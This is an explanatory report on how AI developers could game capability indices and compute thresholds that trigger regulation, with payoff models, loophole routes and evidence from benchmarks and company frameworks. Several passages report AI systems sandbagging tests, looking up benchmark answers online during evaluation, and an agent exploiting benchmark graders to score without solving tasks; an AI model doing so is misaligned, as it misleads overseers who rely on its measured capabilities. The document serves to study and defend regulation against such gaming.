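# How developers could game AI warning indices that trigger regulation, and which defences hold

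## What an AI warning index is and what a trigger changes

An AI warning index combines several measurements of what AI systems can do, or what harm they have caused, into a single number to show when someone should act. The measurements might be scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), the amount of computation used to train a model, or counts of reported incidents. Banks, hospitals and environmental agencies have long used such indices because one number is easier to monitor and write into a rule than a dozen.

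Suppose a town council uses an index to decide when to close the beach at its bathing lake. Each week it takes three readings, all on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 100: the bacteria in the water, its cloudiness, and the number of bathers who report a stomach upset. These are the *components* of the index. The council thinks bacteria matter most, so it gives them a *weight* of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for cloudiness and 0.2 for illness. The weights add up to one. One week the readings are 80, 50 and 30, so the index is 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 61. The council has chosen 60 as its *cutoff*, the value at which a consequence begins. The *trigger* is the rule that attaches the consequence to the cutoff, in this case a bylaw that closes the beach whenever the index is 60 or higher.

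Now suppose the owner of the beach café also takes the water samples. If he fills his bottle where a clean stream runs in, the bacteria reading falls from 80 to 76, the index falls to 59, and the beach stays open even though the lake is as dirty as before. He has *gamed* the index, which means changing a reading without a matching change in what the reading stands for. If he had persuaded the farmers upstream to fence off their cattle, the reading would also have fallen, but that would not be gaming because the water would be cleaner.

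In general, with components $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the index is $I = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, and the trigger takes effect when $I \ge c$, where $c$ is the cutoff. AI developers are often in the same position as the café owner, because they run many of the tests themselves and bear the consequences when the index reaches the cutoff.

### How a measure goes bad

The idea that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used to set policy is older than AI policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit, and it went badly. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, concluded in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a 1975 paper he reprinted in 1984, that a reliable pattern in past data "will tend to collapse" once the authorities use it to control something. This can happen without any cheating, because people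 lend and borrow differently under a new policy.

The psychologist Donald Campbell claimed in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979) that the more a society relies on a number for its decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt that number, and the more the number will distort the process it was meant to monitor. His example was Chicago, which had elaborate precautions for counting votes and very few for the census. People still trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right to, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power. His comparison suggests that safeguards alone may not protect an index that triggers regulation.

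The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was condensing a sentence from Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*. Her version is the most quotable of the three but probably the least useful to a designer, because it doesn't explain how the measure fails.

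*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) considers a regulator who cares about a goal $G$ but cannot observe it, and so acts on a measure $M$, for example by singling out every case in which $M$ exceeds a cutoff. The paper describes four ways in which the link between $M$ and $G$ can fail.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. If a benchmark score equals a model's real capability plus random error, the models with the highest scores will tend to be both capable and lucky. If real capability has four times the variance of the error and both follow a bell curve, a model that scores 20 points above average has an expected capability only 16 points above average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that how much it matters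 depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal. Where large gaps are not so rare, the very highest scores may come mostly from cases with a huge gap, and pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal or even harmful to it. A benchmark whose answers have leaked into some models' training data plausibly has gaps like this, which are small for most models but enormous for a few.

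*Extremal* failure occurs when a reading leaves the range in which someone checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can stand. A benchmark near its ceiling has the same defect. If two models both answer 97 questions out of 100, the test can no longer show that one of them is far more capable. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put this into a formula. They write the power of a test question to tell models apart as

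$$d = \phi(\theta - c_t)\,(1 - z),$$

where $\theta$ is the question's difficulty, $c_t$ is the capability of the best models at time $t$ (not a cutoff), and $z$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which developers or their models have been able to prepare for the question. The function $\phi$ peaks at zero, so a question is most informative when its difficulty matches the best models of the day. As models improve, $\theta - c_t$ sinks below zero and the old questions stop telling them apart, even if $z$ is zero and everyone has behaved honestly. This is a model rather than a measurement, but the mechanism in it is hard to dispute.

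*Causal* failure occurs when the regulator acts on something that connects the measure with the goal. If a government makes reporting of AI incidents compulsory and sets up a simple online form, the incident count will jump even though the systems are no more dangerous. A related error occurs when a measure and a goal merely share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI systems trained against an automatic judge of answer quality, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a judge that has learned to favour length will reward longer answers that are no better.

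*Adversarial* failure requires a second party with its own aims. A developer that wants to stay below a cutoff can put little effort into testing its model, give it poor tools, and accurately report the low score that results. This is usually called under-elicitation, which means testing a model in a way that shows less than it can do, whether deliberately or through lack of effort. Only deliberate under-elicitation is adversarial, but the two kinds can look identical from outside.

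A trigger mainly adds this last kind of failure. The other three are present in any index, even one with no consequences. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an incentive as adding the regulator's measure to the agent's own goal. For a warning index, the added term is the cost of the duty, $D$. The developer's payoff drops by $D$ when $I$ reaches $c$ and is otherwise unchanged. If the cutoff is 60, a developer at 61 can avoid all of $D$ by lowering its score by slightly more than one point, while a developer at 90 would still face the duty after lowering its score by ten. The incentive to game the index is therefore strongest for models just above the cutoff, which are also the ones the regulator is least sure about.

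Developers had reasons to care about scores before any law mentioned them. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. That spending was not necessarily gaming, but it shows that a high score can be valuable to a developer even when it triggers no regulation. The review also covers research showing that developers can program models to underperform on tests, a practice known as sandbagging.

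One critic argued in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that it refers to agents while regressional and extremal failure are defined statistically. The objection is fair, since Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that an adversary works through the other mechanisms. It seems best, then, to read "adversarial" as describing who causes a failure and the other three categories as describing how it happens. For example, a developer that runs a noisy test five times and submits the lowest result is deliberately exploiting regressional error. Remedies for innocent noise, such as averaging over more runs, fail once the developer chooses which runs to report.

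### The triggers that exist

The most elaborate trigger in force is the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, which singles out general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model falls into this class if suitable technical methods, including benchmarks, show that it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps used to measure computation. The Commission may amend that threshold and add benchmarks and indicators as the technology changes.

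According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider whose model exceeds the training-computation threshold may challenge the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that the model's capabilities show it poses none. A low capability reading can therefore already help a provider legally in Europe, even when nobody disputes how much computation was used to train the model.

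For models that the Commission designates individually, *Annex XIII* of the Act lists seven criteria: the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the training data, the training computation, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, reach in the business market and the number of users. The list closely resembles the components of a warning index, but it has no weights. *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, so officials judge them case by case, and no sum has to reach a particular value. A developer therefore cannot calculate how far to move a reading or be certain where it stands.

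American rules have relied even more on computation. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California then came close to adopting a test based on benchmarks. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the version of SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as models trained with enough computation that they could be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The Assembly replaced the benchmark clause with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

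The final wording replaced the Senate's "or" with "and", so a developer could stay outside the law by staying below just one of the two tests instead of both.

California's later law, SB 53 of 2025, kept the 10²⁶ threshold and added a test of company size. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers that have trained a model above that threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including the revenue of affiliated companies. Counting affiliates prevents a developer from avoiding these duties by splitting up the company. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows the same pattern and takes effect in January 2027.

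Legislators have good reasons to like computation because, as *Legal Considerations* points out, it is easy to quantify and verify, developers can estimate it before training begins, and it is harder to manipulate than most alternatives. But computation is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and either proxy can fail. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that the first is already failing, since developers can now obtain capability by using computation when a model is used instead of when it is trained.

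The companies' own frameworks set thresholds based on capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "High" and "Critical" levels in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "Critical Capability Levels", and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also contains capability thresholds. These are triggers in the full sense, though voluntary ones. However, their cutoffs are described in words, in terms of what a model could help someone do. The company chooses most of the tests, judges whether the results fit the description, and faces the added requirements if they do.

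No law in force in late 2026 appears to use a composite capability score as its trigger. Every threshold in Ansari's survey is based on training computation. The survey covers only three instruments and omits the American states, but the California and New York laws do not use a composite score either. A warning index with legal force is therefore still only a possibility, and evidence about how developers would treat one has to come from related cases.

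Still, *A proposal to identify high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models*, an external study in a series on the EU AI Act, recommends a single capability measure drawn from a varied set of existing benchmarks. It uses principal components analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted combination of scores along which models differ most. If models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in coding and science, one combination captures most of the difference between strong and weak models, and a regulator could set a cutoff on it. The weights would come from the data instead of a committee's judgement. Adopting this method would make the benchmark clause of Article 51 much like the lake bylaw.

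### Composite numbers that already exist

A regulator short of time could use an existing index. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles the Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks. It estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing models tested on several of them, and a model scores higher by doing well on harder ones. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method and some of its staff worked on it, though Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product and publishes the code. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares commercial models, produces the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from evaluations in areas such as reasoning and coding into one score.

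Anthropic compiles its R&D Automation Index by using its own models to rate how much of its research and development work is led by its model Claude. If a legal duty on Anthropic ever depended on this index, the company would be both collecting the evidence and assessing it.

None of the three carries a legal trigger today. Attaching one would give developers the motive described above, and a designer would have to decide in advance how to counter it. One option is to keep the weights undisclosed until the readings are in, so that the café owner cannot tell whether bacteria or cloudiness will count for more. Another is a divergence alarm, a rule that calls for an investigation when indicators that normally move together diverge, as when the water tests clean but bathers keep falling ill. Either might catch someone who tampers with one bottle. But a developer may be able to move one reading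 or all of them, and may want the index lower or, for marketing, higher. Which of the two defences resists gaming better, and against which kind?

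## Working out which way each developer wants the number to move

How a developer might game an index depends on which way it wants the number to move. Many developers have reasons to want both a higher and a lower number, because the capability score that attracts customers can also bring duties. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model, released that February, as the most capable coding agent to date. It also states that this is the first launch OpenAI has treated as High in cybersecurity, which meant extra safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced the classification himself on X.

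*Upward gaming* means making a reading look higher than it should be, for example by submitting only the best of several versions to a public leaderboard. *Downward gaming* means making it look lower. Which one benefits a developer depends largely on where the developer stands relative to the cutoff.

### A small model of the incentive

Suppose that each index point is worth 1 to a developer in sales and reputation, that the cutoff is 62, and that the duty beginning there costs 5. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that the developer can lower its reading at no cost and with no risk of discovery, but cannot raise it. (If raising it were free too, everyone would report 100.)

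A developer whose model is truly at 65 gets 65 − 5 = 60 by reporting the truth. If it tests the model a little less thoroughly and reports just under 62, it avoids the 5-point deduction and gets almost 62, so it hides about three points. A developer at 70 gets 65 by reporting the truth and almost 62 by hiding, so it reports the truth and accepts the trigger.

| True level | Payoff from the truth | Payoff from reporting just under 62 | Choice |
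|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | out of reach | truth |
| 63 | 58 | almost 62 | hide |
| 65 | 60 | almost 62 | hide |
| 70 | 65 | almost 62 | truth |

The two payoffs are equal at 67. Every developer whose true figure is between 62 and 67 reports just under 62, so nobody reports a figure in that range. If there were ten models in each one-point interval, the interval just under the cutoff would hold sixty, ten that belong there and fifty from above. Economists call this pile-up *bunching*.

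More generally, if a point is worth $v$, the duty costs $D$ and the cutoff is $c$, a developer at true level $t$ above the cutoff hides when

$$vt - D < vc, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad t < c + \frac{D}{v}.$$

A heavier duty therefore widens the range of scores that no developer reports. If the duty cost 20 instead of 5, developers would report scores under 62 for models whose true scores are as high as 82, and the strictest rule would miss the most models.

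The same pattern appears in the economics of taxation. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) analyses a "notch", an income at which the tax bill suddenly jumps. In its model, taxpayers cluster at the notch and nobody earns just above it. In practice, some people remain at incomes where they would be better off earning less, as Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) reports that typical data have no clean gap and attributes this to mistakes and to obstacles that stop people adjusting their incomes.

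The pattern would probably be even less clear in an AI index. Test scores are noisy, so a developer aiming for 61.9 to stay under a cutoff of 62 might score 62.4, and a careful one would aim for 60. Because there are few frontier developers, three models could easily fall just under a cutoff by chance. Statistical tests for bunching can account for some of this, but the lack of a visible gap would not show that every developer had been honest.

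Hiding points usually has a downside for the developer. Suppose each hidden point lowers its payoff by 1, perhaps because it has to leave useful features out of the version it submits. The developer at 65 now gets 62 − 3 = 59 if it hides, which is less than the 60 it gets by reporting truthfully. The empty stretch shrinks to between 62 and 64.5.

Penalties also narrow the range of scores at which developers hide. A one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 20 is an expected penalty of 2, so developers stop hiding at a score of 65 instead of 67. The penalty would have to be 50, ten times the cost of the duty, to stop all hiding at those odds. Developers just above the cutoff are the last to be deterred, because they give up the fewest points and still avoid the whole duty.

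This analysis assumes that developers maximise their expected payoff. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) makes the same assumption in its model but warns that real providers may dislike risk, reason imperfectly or coordinate. Developers who dislike risk would be easier to regulate, since a small chance of a ruinous penalty would deter them more than its expected cost suggests. Coordination would make the regulator's job harder, because developers that all held their scores down would lose fewer sales to one another.

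Suppose every developer can also add up to three points to its reading without losing anything. A developer at 60 raises its reading to just under 62. One at 66, which would previously have lowered its reading to stay under the cutoff, now reports 69 and accepts the duty, because subtracting 5 points for the duty still leaves it with 64. The models with readings just under the cutoff now have true scores anywhere from 59 to almost 64. A regulator looking at two readings of 61.9 could not tell which developer had inflated its score and which had suppressed it.

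### Interests that do not turn on the cutoff

Developers have no reason to hold down a safety score, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, because a high score pleases both customers and regulators. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the release of the company's GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also calls Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one most likely to stay within the limits set for it. The figures may well be accurate. But if a warning index included such a score, with more refusals lowering the index, every developer would have the same motive to raise the score, whether its model stood at 40 or 90. The manipulation would therefore not show up as a cluster of results at a cutoff.

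A large developer may even welcome a trigger. Suppose it scores 80 and already has the required safeguards, so the duty costs it only 1, while a smaller rival at 63 faces the full 5. The large developer would want a low cutoff and an accurate score for its rival. It would probably put more effort into influencing the choice of benchmarks than into moving its own score. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the related argument that compulsory tests of every new model for dangerous capabilities would ruin many startups and entrench the biggest companies, so regulators should first use training computation to decide which models to test.

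This motive is hard to infer from what companies say. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers while sparing smaller ones unnecessary burdens. A company worried about catastrophe would write that, but so might one that wanted its closest competitors to face the same costs.

A developer can save money just by delaying the duty. Suppose the duty costs 1 a month over the five months in which a model sells well. The developer at 70 had no reason to hide, but it still saves 2 by disputing the result for two months, even if it then loses. Slow evidence makes such disputes easier. In explaining the February revision of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says it supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by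 the time they finish. There is no sign that Anthropic wanted the delay, but another developer could use a similar one to prolong a dispute.

### What companies have actually declared

The model predicts that a developer unsure whether it has reached a cutoff will report that it has not. OpenAI has done the opposite at least twice. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI later judged GPT-5.2-Codex very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and predicted that its models would soon reach that level. It again lacked definitive evidence for GPT-5.3-Codex, but activated the safeguards because it could not rule High out. Altman was less cautious in his post, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our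 first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It would also slow the model's development and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra its first model to reach Critical. The company delayed parts of the release and initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers.

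Astra is weaker evidence of candour than it looks. It scored perfectly on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and it broke out of a hardened browser in expert-led tests. OpenAI was therefore probably in the position of the developer at 70, which accepts the trigger anyway. The two precautionary declarations are harder to reconcile with the model, because the evidence was ambiguous and OpenAI could easily have defended a lower classification.

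One possible explanation is that declaring imposed little burden. Anthropic also adopted safeguards when its models approached a threshold without clearly passing it, and says it found it could introduce its stricter set at reasonable cost. Caution can also earn credit. NTI's *Risky Business* presented OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT agent as a practice for other developers to follow. And some people at these companies presumably believe in the thresholds they wrote. In the model, each of these reasons lowers $D$ and narrows the range in which hiding benefits the developer.

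The public record is also lopsided, since outsiders see the declarations but can do little to check a model that its developer placed just below a threshold. GPT-5.2-Codex may have belonged below High, but it is difficult for anyone outside OpenAI to know. A regulator also can't infer much about how a company would treat an expensive legal duty from how it treats a cheap voluntary one.

### Changing what a threshold costs

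A company that writes its own trigger can also change the consequence. Anthropic's earlier policy implied that it would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company rewrote the policy partly because it gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare higher thresholds, since these would bring very burdensome measures or even a pause. Anthropic's description of its own incentives is close to the payoff model.

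The new version took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the implied general commitment to pause. It moved the most demanding security measures into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also removed a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but kept a higher one for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic had issued four more versions by July.

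If a rewrite like this cuts the burden of the duty from 5 to 1, the range in which a developer gains by hiding shrinks from five points to one. Declarations become more believable but have smaller consequences. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favourably, because they thought an honest policy was better than commitments the company would not keep. They still worried that other companies would weaken their policies without adding similar reports, and noted that Anthropic would largely be assessing itself.

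Anthropic's main justification was that a responsible developer that stopped alone would fall behind and leave those with the weakest protections to set the pace. Its policy still provides for delay with highly capable models if the company has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk. The burden of a duty therefore depends on who else is bound by it. If four of the five points in the example come from falling behind rivals, a rule that binds every developer would reduce each one's loss to about one point. That is a fairly good reason to expect more honest reporting under a law that covers everyone than under one company's promise.

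### Avoidance without lying

A reading can fall for reasons unrelated to regulation. Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, the first such drop in the GPT series. Since several rules count training computation, the drop might look like an attempt to avoid them.

Epoch AI gives technical and commercial reasons. New methods for training models to reason meant that a given level of performance needed roughly a tenth of the initial training. Applying those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken time that OpenAI did not have, with Anthropic ahead in coding. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's coding as a disaster next to a smaller Anthropic model's. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to use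 more computation again, whereas a developer trying to stay below a threshold would want to keep the figure down. These are outsiders' inferences and cannot rule out a regulatory motive, but the case provides no evidence of one.

Some people doubt that large developers would evade a threshold. Transformer calls secret training of a frontier model "vanishingly unlikely", because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government with a good chance of getting caught. In the payoff model, this means the expected penalty would far exceed the cost of complying with the duty, which seems right for outright concealment.

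But a developer may not need to conceal anything. In a post written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI describes several ways to make a model more capable using computation that the rules often don't count. One is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training computation, and current rules typically count only the small model's training. Another is to give a model tools such as web search, which add capability after training. Google DeepMind has an interest in the debate because computation thresholds apply to developers like it, but these methods are openly and widely used.

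Lawful adjustment of this kind carries no penalty, so only the engineering cost can deter it. The change may even save money, because smaller models are cheaper to run. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) treats reducing formal exposure to a rule, instead of actual harm, as a rational response to regulation that grows stricter with assessed risk. Under-elicitation can also be lawful, unless the rule specifies how hard a developer must try to bring out its model's abilities.

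## How each component can be moved

How much a developer can gain from gaming an index depends on how easily it can move each reading. Readings differ in whether they are easier to raise or to lower. The index's designer also needs to know whether moving a reading breaks any rule, and who could notice.

### Training computation

A developer can raise its computation total only by buying more computation or exaggerating. Exaggeration might impress investors, since outsiders have no official figures for many models, but a regulator could detect a false report from a cloud provider's records. Developers usually have more incentive to lower the total, and how far they can lower it depends on what the rule counts.

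The EU AI Act counts the cumulative computation used to train a model, which under Recital 111 includes pre-training (the long first stage, which gives a model its general abilities), fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and the generation of artificial training data. President Biden's order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to make a model more capable while reducing the computation that is counted, and suggests a fix for each.

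The simplest way to stay under a compute threshold is to present more training as fine-tuning. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a developer already has a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵. A larger model trained from scratch would cross the threshold, so the developer keeps training the old one on general data and calls the extra work fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15% of the original computation, because it typically takes less than 1% and a huge number of people do it.

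They derive that figure from published data on how a model's error shrinks as training computation $C$ grows, roughly in proportion to $C^{-0.15}$. Since the error varies by about 1% through chance alone, they treat a 2% drop as the smallest reliable improvement. Achieving it means multiplying the computation by

$$0.98^{-1/0.15} \approx 1.144,$$

an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. The repair leaves a small gap of its own. Fine-tuning the model above with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 13% of the original, would bring the true total to 1.02 × 10²⁶ without counting. At least the developer could not widen the gap by splitting the work into several rounds, because Pistillo and Villalobos would add the rounds together.

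A developer can save more computation by training a new model with help from an old one. Distillation does this, and in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) an older system can give a new one a similar head start. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that these methods can cut the computation needed by up to about tenfold. The researchers therefore suggest either lowering the threshold tenfold for such models, to 10²⁴ operations in Europe, or covering every model trained with help from one that exceeded the threshold, even if the developer never released the older model. Regulators could enforce the second option only if they checked for models that developers keep in-house.

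A tenfold adjustment is near the high end of what the evidence supports. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less computation, a 2.5-fold reduction. An adjustment as large as tenfold would therefore catch some models well below the intended level of capability.

Developers can also use model expansion, which means adding untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the enlarged version. Because part of the expanded model is already trained, it needs between 20% and 76% less computation than a model trained from scratch. European law would probably add together the computation from both rounds of training but would not adjust for this reduction. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a European threshold for expanded models of 5 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or 2 × 10²⁴ if regulators assume the largest reduction.

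The fourth route leaves training unchanged and uses more computation for inference, the running of a finished model. The model might, for example, produce many answers to each request and submit the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per request can replace roughly a hundredfold increase in training computation. They propose converting the excess into its training equivalent and adding it to the model's training total. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations that used a thousand times the usual computation per request would then count as a 10²⁶ model, far above the European threshold.

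That repair looks like the hardest to enforce. The total computation used in training is fixed once training ends, but the computation used per request can change daily, and the company running the model may not be the one that trained it. Heavy inference makes every request more expensive, which limits its appeal for a mass-market product, but a developer could still offer it to a few customers willing to pay.

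All four methods have ordinary engineering uses and are lawful unless a rule prohibits them. Cloud companies are probably the outsiders best placed to notice them because, as Ansari points out, the same companies often supply computation for both training and inference. However, monitoring individual requests would intrude on users' privacy, and a developer with its own data centres has no cloud provider to record its activity.

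### Benchmark scores

The mildest way to raise a benchmark score is to train on tasks like those in the test without using the actual questions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried this with data from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors enter a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. With the amount of training held fixed, increasing the Arena's share of the training data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

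Whether this is gaming depends on what the component is meant to measure. The model did get better at pleasing Arena visitors, but if the component is meant to measure general capability, most of the gain is spurious. The practice is lawful. It is also hard to spot, because a fresh set of similar questions would show the same improvement, so an evaluator would need a different kind of test.

Contamination is a cruder problem, in which a benchmark's questions or answers end up in a model's training data. It can happen by accident because many benchmarks are on public websites. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited contamination when it recommended abandoning SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems from real software projects. A developer can search its training data for leaked items, but outsiders usually can't.

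Models can also find the answers during the test. NIST, the American standards agency, describes how the evaluator Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The test environment apparently contained later versions of the code, so the model could read the solutions. Evaluators can catch this by checking what the model opened.

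Selective submission, in which a developer publishes only its best result, requires no change to any model. Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the Arena let a few companies test versions privately and withdraw scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, while academic laboratories tested none.

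Developers could also enter a different version of a model on the leaderboard from the one they released to the public. Singh and colleagues cite The Verge's coverage of Meta doing this with Llama 4 Maverick. The score may have been accurate for the version Meta entered, but customers were getting a different one.

To measure how much luck could contribute, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model made by Cohere. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The difference is within the margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a developer that could choose between the two scores would be choosing between results that differ only by chance.

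The gain grows with the number of draws. If chance gives each score a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best of two identical copies will on average score $0.56\sigma$ above their true level, the best of ten about $1.5\sigma$, and the best of 27 about $2\sigma$. A 20-point margin suggests that $\sigma$ is about 10, so the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above their true level.

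Real versions also differ in quality, which adds regressional error. Suppose the true differences between versions also have a standard deviation of 10. The combined spread is then $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14$, and the highest-scoring of 27 versions scores about 28 points above the average. On average, only half of that lead reflects better quality.

Singh and colleagues ran their own simulation, but report its result inconsistently. They put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Their live test is easier to interpret. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the authors disclose that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. This gave them a motive to criticise the Arena, but also a way to run the experiment.

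Private testing also gives developers more data, because every version collects questions from visitors. When Singh and colleagues went from one version to three, their share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A company could use those questions for the training described above.

The Arena's rules permitted all this. Its operators knew which company owned each private model, but Singh and colleagues had to work this out by collecting thousands of votes. They recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Permanent publication would also help against a developer that submitted its weakest version to get a low reading.

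Selective reporting can affect composite indices too. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick some of the results that feed into its Capabilities Index, so it adds its own test results and those from independent leaderboards, which appear whether or not the model does well. These additions are less effective against training for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively, so the index may understate how far those models lag behind.

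Many benchmarks for AI agents use a program to decide whether the agent succeeded, and that program can also be exploited. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers built to exploit flaws in such tests. It scored 100% on five of the eight benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without solving a single task. These results do not show that any company earned its published scores this way.

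A benchmark pass can overstate what a model has achieved even when nobody has cheated. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a study in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers of software projects in SWE-bench Verified to review fixes written by AI models. The maintainers would not have accepted many of the fixes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The study covered only three of the benchmark's twelve projects, but it suggests that a developer could train a model to pass the automatic tests while it still fails to do much of the real job.

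### The harness

A benchmark score depends on both the model and its *harness*, the software, tools and settings used to run it on the test. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI concludes that the harness determines performance on this benchmark as much as the model's raw capabilities do.

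Simpler tests are less sensitive to how they are run. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, using different instructions and settings. The scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few questions.

One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation. In September 2026 the foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working information. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models.

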